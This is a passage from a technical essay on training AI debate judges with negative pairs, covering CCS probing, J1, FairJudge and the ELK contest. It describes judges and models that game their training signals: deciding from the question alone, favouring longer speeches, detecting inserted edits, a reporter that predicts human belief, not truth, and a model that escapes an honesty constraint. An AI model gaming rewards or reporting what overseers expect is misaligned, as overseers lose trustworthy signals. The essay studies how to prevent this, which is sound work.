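Another of the researchers' checks needs no labels. They had each version of the generator debate critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and had each version of the critic debate generators chosen the same way. Against a fixed critic, later generators won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed generator, later critics won more often for roughly the first 25%. If the judge had ignored what the players wrote, every pairing would have had the same win rate. Such a check could reveal a judge that decided the car ban debate from the question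 alone, but debaters would produce the same pattern whether they had learned to make better arguments or only to write more persuasively.

### When a critic's argument reaches the verdict

A judge that favours neither player can also fail to benefit from a critic. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, which they did not train. In each debate, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared these debates with consultancy.

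| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points |

The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. The two smallest changes are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones they rejected stayed roughly the same. The drop in wrong acceptances matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards faulty reasoning.

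Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions that must both hold. The critic must recognise wrong solutions better than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. The researchers reviewed the judges' replies and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own verification. In debates, the rate was at least 91% for the three pairs that gained. For gpt-oss it was 31%, down from 82% in consultancy, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was 53%, down from 67%. Adding a critic made the judges in these two pairs check less themselves.

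Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects from each other or from general ability. The results are still consistent with a difficulty that Kenton and colleagues reported. When they used the true answers to reward a critic for leading their frozen judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to recognise wrong solutions when they rewarded it for that directly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too resistant to revising its first assessment. A judge that resists revision gives the critic nearly the same reward for good and bad critiques. This is a milder form of the problem with a verdict that depends only on the question, where the training signal vanishes.

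Later speeches had even less influence than the critic's opening. In the three pairs that gained, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage from adding a rebuttal with their standard judge. When they weakened the judge by disabling its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy nearly to the level of the standard judge without one. A speech may therefore provide a useful reward with one judge and almost none with another.

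We can measure the critic's advantage over the judge only on questions with known answers. On a contested question, the judge's checking is easier to observe than that advantage, because a reader can see whether the judge tests a claim about air pollution or only repeats it. But the verdict may not depend on those checks, just as the science model calculated correctly and then answered 0.

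## What could serve as a negative example in debate training

Paraphrases and swaps can't expose a judge that decides from the question alone, because training on them only rewards the judge for repeating a verdict. To penalise such a judge, a developer needs negative pairs, which are pairs of inputs that should get different verdicts. SimCLR can use almost any other picture as a negative example. In debate training, the second input could be a debate on another question, the negated claim, or the same debate with altered arguments. A developer could also use questions with known answers, since any two with opposite answers form a negative pair.

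| Negative example | Always "yes" | Always 50% | From the question alone | The longer speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on another question | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Negated claim, plus a reward for confidence | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Altered arguments of the same length | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Question with a known answer | caught | caught | missed if the judge already knows the answer | missed if the right side usually writes more |

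### Debates on other questions

The closest equivalent of SimCLR would treat every other debate in the batch as a negative example for the debate on the car ban. This assumes that two random questions usually deserve different verdicts. If yes/no verdicts are evenly split, about half of these pairs are false negatives. The Dasgupta–Ghosh score works better here because it subtracts the average agreement between questions without requiring any particular pair to differ.

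Either version penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict, but not one that ignores the speeches. Choosing more similar questions, such as whether to ban all private cars and whether to ban only diesel cars, would not solve this, because the judge could still answer each without reading the debate. The developer would also have to know that the two verdicts should differ.

The developer could instead apply the contrastive term to the judge's written reasons, which can vary in many more ways than a verdict. The judge would then have to write something specific to each debate, but a summary of the speeches would satisfy the term, and the verdict would not have to depend on it.

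### The negated claim

If a city should ban private cars, it should not refrain from banning them. A developer can therefore require opposite answers to "Should the city ban private cars?" and "Should the city refrain from banning private cars?" without knowing which answer is right. This assumes only that the two claims are exact opposites.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a method on this idea called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It looks for knowledge inside a language model without changing the model. For each yes/no question, CCS makes two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activations on each. A probe, here a simple linear classifier, turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Let p⁺ be the probability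 for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. Training minimises the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Each term alone has a trivial solution. The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one of them is zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
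| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could give every statement a probability of 50%. Without the consistency term, it could call every statement false.

The two terms still allow a probe that calls every "Yes" statement true and every "No" statement false. A debate judge that favoured every proposal, however the question was worded, would behave the same way. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation before training, and do the same for the "No" statements. A linear probe then has the same average log-odds on both groups, so its log-odds cannot be positive on every "Yes" statement and negative on every "No" statement. This is a constraint on the whole dataset, similar to the batch statistics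 that prevent collapse in VICReg.

CCS worked fairly well on questions with clear answers. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues added wrongly answered questions to one model's prompt, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS was still right 83.8% of the time. The CCS loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "yes", so the CCS scores use whichever labelling is more accurate. Peer prediction has the same limit, since it cannot penalise a judge that reverses every verdict.

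The confidence term is harder to justify for the car ban. Burns and colleagues designed it for questions with a well-defined answer, where a 50% probability can only reflect ignorance. A judge that gives the ban 60% support after a close debate may be right to be unsure, but its confidence loss would be 0.16, compared with 0.01 at 90% support. Training on this loss would push the judge towards certainty on every question, much as majority-vote training reinforces whichever answer is ahead early on.

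### Why negation leaves the answer open

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss. If h is any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰ such rules, more than a million, and the loss is the same for all of them. They include the topic rule and any rule by which a judge could reach confident verdicts from the question alone.

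They also show that there is no advantage in being right when a probe is less than certain. If it gives the two statements probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, exchanging these numbers reverses the answer without changing the loss. Someone could do this on any set of questions. (For probabilities that do not add up to 1, the proof needs a slightly corrected, symmetrical version of the confidence term.)

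These theorems prove that wrong solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns when the text contains a distraction. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly.

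A more realistic distraction was the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent her beliefs at all, because they could get the same result by checking whether her word matches the word at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then made her mistake on companies while classifying other topics well.

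The consistency term may have contributed little to the original success of CCS. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, has no consistency requirement, yet it gave similar answers to CCS when applied to the differences between paired activations. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that both methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step that removes other prominent features before the search. This method still relies on knowledge being the most prominent feature left, and on the car ban question nobody could check whether it was.

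These experiments used older models and trained a small probe instead of a judge, so we can't use them to predict how often a debate judge would fail. But the proof applies to any model, and a debate transcript is full of distracting opinions. A judge could adopt the view of whichever debater spoke last or sounded most certain, and answer the negated question to match. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that further consistency rules would help, because a model can represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs obey the same rules. A competent debater's position is also coherent whether or not it is right.

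### The same question with altered arguments

A judge that ignores the transcript will give the same verdict when an argument changes, so a developer can catch it by changing the arguments and keeping the question. For example, suppose the speech for the car ban relies on a trial in which closing a city centre to cars cut asthma admissions by 12%. The developer could make any of these changes:

- replace the sentence about the trial with an equally long sentence about the history of the city centre,
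- change the result of the trial from 12% to 1%,
- replace the whole speech for the ban with a speech from a debate about school meals.

Each change weakens the case for the ban, so a judge that weighs the speeches should support the ban less, while a judge that decides from the question alone will support it as much as before. If the developer deleted the sentence instead, the speech would be shorter, and a judge that always picks the longer speech might change its verdict and appear to have followed the argument.

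If the developer replaces both speeches with irrelevant text, they measure the verdict the judge would give from the question alone. This doesn't produce a negative pair, because a careful judge has to fall back on its prior opinion, which may match its verdict after the debate.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) tests language models with small, meaningful changes to their inputs. A contrast set is a collection of inputs close to an original input, together with their correct labels. A model is "contrast consistent" on the set only if it labels every input correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer fails whenever the set contains two different labels. A model with an independent 90% chance of labeling each input correctly would pass only 66% of four-input sets. The test requires a correct label for each altered input, and a debate on the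 car ban has no such labels.

Work on images gives another reason to include such pairs. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore some changes, and the model may then also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard datasets without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the standard classification loss, which does not require a network to use all the relevant evidence.

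Training for robustness can make the problem worse. A common way to protect an image classifier is to train it to give the same answer after any change below a certain size. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on models with mathematical guarantees of robustness. The changes were small enough for the guarantee to cover, so the model's answer stayed the same, but human labellers said the image now belonged to a different class.

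The size of a change is an even worse guide to its effect on meaning in text. Adding "not" to the sentence about the asthma trial changes one word and reverses the evidence. If a developer trains a judge to ignore random one-word changes, some of them will reverse the evidence in the same way, and the judge will learn to overlook them. Training on altered arguments would counteract this by penalising the judge when it misses a change that matters.

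### Requiring a direction

Rewarding a judge whenever its verdict changes is not enough. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains why, drawing on a contest about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. In the contest's main example, a camera guards a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and make the camera show it still in place, so a person watching would see the same picture whether or not it had been stolen. A reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, should answer "yes, the diamond is there" if it is still there and "no" if it has been stolen. A reporter that only predicts what the person would believe answers "yes" in both cases.

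Several contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It picks at random among the situations that fit the picture, so its answers vary without being informative.

A debate judge could do something similar by favouring the ban if the two speeches together contain an even number of words. Swapping the order of the speeches or rewording the question would not change its verdict, because neither changes the word count. About half of all edits that alter the count would change the verdict.

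The remedy is to specify which way the verdict should move. Let p be the judge's support for the ban after the original debate, and p′ its support after an edit that weakens the case for the ban. A suitable loss is

max(0, m − (p − p′)),

where m is the smallest drop the developer will accept. With m = 0.2, a judge whose support falls from 70% to 40% has no loss. A judge that ignores the speeches has a loss of 0.2. If an edit makes the word count odd or even at random, the word-counting judge gives the same verdict half the time, moves the right way a quarter of the time and moves the wrong way a quarter of the time. Its average loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.4, twice that of a judge that never moves.

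This loss is a contrastive term, because it penalises matching outputs on a negative pair, but it also requires the outputs to differ in the right direction. A judge can still satisfy it by changing its output for a bad reason. For example, a judge that only counts statistics would support the ban less when a statistic is removed, regardless of what the statistic meant.

### Questions with known answers

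Adding questions with known answers to the training is the most direct way to rule out constant verdicts, as the accuracy term did for MedGemma. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines known answers with an order swap to train a judge that reads a request and two responses, reasons about them, and names the better one. In one version of the training, the judge gets a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly in both orders, and 0 otherwise. A judge that always picks the first response is right in only one order for every pair, so its reward is always 0.

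The labels come from how the pairs were made. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 are mathematics problems, where the worse response has the wrong final answer. The other 17,000 start from real requests to a chatbot, many with no checkable answer. A language model writes a distorted version of the request and responds to that, and this response is labeled as the worse one. Nobody has to judge which response is better, but the labels are right only if answering a slightly different question always produces a worse answer.

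Whitehouse and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary training on both orders, where each correct verdict earns its own reward. They started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, which contains responses to questions with checkable answers, and JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs.

| Version | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: verdict flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict flips |
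|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Separate reward for each order | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Reward only if right in both | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent, but no more accurate in a single order. On PPE Correctness, single-order accuracy was 58.4% to 59.2% with separate rewards and 58.2% to 58.4% with the stricter one. Many of the flips seem to have become consistent errors. The reported figures imply that the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 22–24% to about 27%, though on JudgeBench there was no clear change. The stricter reward permits this because a judge gets nothing for a pair whether it flips or is wrong in both orders, whereas with separate rewards it gets half the maximum for flipping and nothing for being wrong in both.

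Whitehouse and colleagues got better results with a simpler solution, which was to train the same model to score each response separately so that order could not affect the result. This judge ranked 53.8% of the PPE pairs correctly and gave tied scores on 9.4%. Separate scoring is less suitable for debates, where debaters answer each other and a judge needs to read their speeches together.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a judge for consistency using a method that depends on labels. The aim is for the judge to reach compatible conclusions when it scores two answers separately and when it compares them directly. The paper describes the last stage of training as rewarding agreement between these two formats. But according to the formula in its appendix, the "consistency reward" for a comparison is 2 if the verdict agrees with reference scores already attached to the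 two answers and 0 otherwise, so it never compares two of the judge's own outputs. An earlier stage also uses outside guidance, by training the judge to prefer a stronger model's judgments to its own.

FairJudge therefore provides little evidence about training for consistency without labels. Its 8-billion-parameter judge gave compatible results across the two formats in 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the model it started from. Leaving out the last stage lowered agreement with human judgments from 76.8% to 74.5% on one test. The gains could come from learning the reference scores, which would improve both accuracy and consistency.

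Questions with known answers do not necessarily catch a judge that looks only at the question and ignores the debate. If the judge already knows that cats are mammals, it can give the right verdict without reading a debate about it. The developer would have to choose questions the judge cannot answer alone, such as questions about a document that only the debaters have read. Even then, the judge might read the speeches on factual questions and ignore them on moral ones, since it can usually tell the two kinds apart by their wording.

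### A combined score on invented numbers

A developer could combine several kinds of negative pair in one score. Let M⁺ be the share of positive pairs, such as paraphrases and order swaps, on which the judge favours the same position. Let M_q be the share of pairs of different questions that get the same verdict, and M_n the share of negated questions that get the same answer as the original. Let M_t be the share of transcripts on which the verdict wrongly stays the same after the winning side's decisive evidence is removed without changing the length of its speech. One score subtracts the average of M_q, M_n and M_t from M⁺, and a stricter one subtracts the largest. All the numbers in this table are invented.

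| Judge | M⁺ | M_q | M_n | M_t | Average version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the question alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The longer speech | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.4 |

The average version ranks the careful judge first, but only narrowly. If that judge's verdicts were noisier, with M⁺ at 0.8, M_n at 0.2 and M_t at 0.4, its score would fall to 0.43, below that of the judge that never reads the debate, whose perfect results on the easy tests would make up for its complete failure on the altered transcripts. The strict version doesn't allow this, so the noisier judge would still score 0.3 and the trivial judges 0.

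Neither version shows that a judge's verdicts are correct. Also rewarding accuracy on labelled questions would help with factual errors, but a judge that gives too little weight to, say, disabled access could still do well on everything in the table.

None of the debate experiments described earlier tested a score like this. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen, and Elasky and colleagues did not train their models. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model that judged its own arguments, but their reward did not include a term for changing the verdict when an argument changed.

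### Judges that detect the edits

A judge trained on altered transcripts can learn a new shortcut, which is to recognise the alterations. A sentence that a language model has inserted may differ in style from the rest of the speech, or the rebuttal may answer a point that is no longer there. Suppose a judge rules against a speech when it notices an edit, and otherwise decides from the question alone. With the same invented numbers, M_t falls to 0, and the strict score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, higher than the careful judge's 0.4.

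To solve this, the developer needs sham edits, which are harmless changes to the winning speech made by the same model in the same style. These are positive pairs, since the verdict should stay the same. If sham edits made up half of all positive pairs, the edit detector would get all of those pairs wrong, M⁺ would fall to 0.5, and its strict score would be 0. Editing the losing side's speech as well would not solve the problem, because the judge would rule against that side, which is the right result.

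Sham edits work only if the judge cannot tell them from real ones by some other sign. The developer could ask a debater to write each speech from scratch, with or without access to the asthma trial, so that the judge has no inserted sentence to find. As a check, the developer could also leave some types of edit out of training and test the judge on those.

J1 carries a similar risk. In its training data, the worse response to a chatbot request answers a distorted version of that request, so a judge could do well in training by checking which response is off topic. J1's improvement on separate benchmarks suggests that it learned more than this shortcut, but does not show how much of the training reward came from it.

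Altered facts also cause a problem for judges that don't cheat. If the judge has information about the real asthma trial, it may detect that the new figure is false and keep its verdict for that reason. Training would then penalise it for using accurate information. Invented cities and trials avoid this problem, but they make the debate less like the ones people want to judge.

### Who decides which changes matter

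The main objection to negative pairs on contested questions is that choosing them requires the value judgements that debate was supposed to settle. Suppose a developer removes the evidence about shopkeepers' lost trade from the speech against the ban and requires the verdict to move towards the ban. Someone who thinks children's health always outweighs commercial losses would not change their mind, and neither would someone who thinks the city has no right to restrict driving. The training would penalise a judge whose verdict reflected either view, even if that verdict took careful account of both speeches.

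One reply is to use only changes whose effect everyone agrees on. People who weigh health and trade differently can agree that the case for the ban is no stronger if asthma admissions fell by 1% instead of 12%, so the judge's support for the ban should not rise after that change. But a judge whose support never changes also meets this requirement. To exclude that judge, the developer has to require support to fall by some m above zero, which amounts to saying how much asthma should matter.

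The developer could reduce this problem by averaging over many edits to the same debate. The edits would change the evidence on health, trade, disabled access and so on, and each drop would be the fall in support for the side that the edit weakens. The loss would be max(0, m − average drop). A judge that gives most weight to health would respond to some of the edits, and one that gives most weight to trade would respond to others, so both could pass. A question-only judge would fail because its average drop would be zero. This method assumes only that some of the arguments should make a difference. It would still penalise a judge with a firm principle against bans, and it would accept one that responded to a single trivial feature of the edits.

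Training only on changes that all reviewers agree are relevant also reduces the number of usable pairs. For example, if each reviewer independently accepted 80% of the proposed edits as clearly relevant, five reviewers would all accept about 33% of them, and ten would all accept about 11%. The edits they all accepted would probably concern facts more often than values, so the judge would get the least training on the part of the question that people disagree about most.

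The judge being trained must not choose the pairs. The forum post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes a model with two outputs, one meant to answer honestly and one that predicts what a person would say. Training requires the two to agree, except on questions the person would not understand. The model contains its own representation of the person, so it can meet the requirement by modeling someone who understands nothing, which makes the exception cover every question. In the same way, a judge that decided which edits were relevant could classify all of them as irrelevant. The decision has to come from people or from a model that the training does not change.

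In the comments below the post, one person compares requiring the two outputs to agree to contrastive learning and suggests that it might cause collapse. Another replies that negative examples prevent this. The commenters then discuss BYOL, which works without negative examples, but nobody says what a negative example would be for an honest answer.

An earlier exchange in the same discussion is more useful for contested questions. A commenter doubts that training only on answers people are sure of would carry over to questions of value. They argue that physical laws constrain facts so tightly that a model can learn a lot from a few examples, but nothing similar seems to constrain preferences. The post's author expects a model that has really learned to answer honestly to do so on open questions too. Another participant suggests asking people only whether one answer is much worse than another,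 and training the model to avoid the clearly bad ones. For debates, this would mean using pairs in which one side's case has clearly failed.

The J1 results give some evidence on this disagreement, since Whitehouse and colleagues also tested their judges on pairs of responses that people had ranked by preference. The smaller judge, trained with separate rewards for each order, improved by 3.9 percentage points on these pairs and by 4.5 on questions with checkable answers. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved by 7.2 points on checkable questions but only 0.4 on preferences, from 65.9% to 66.3%. This small improvement does not prove that the training failed to transfer, because there may have been little left to gain. People disagree about which response is better, which limits how well any judge can predict their preferences, and even the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. Preferences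 between chatbot responses are also very different from a moral question such as the car ban, where agreement with the majority would not show that a verdict was right.
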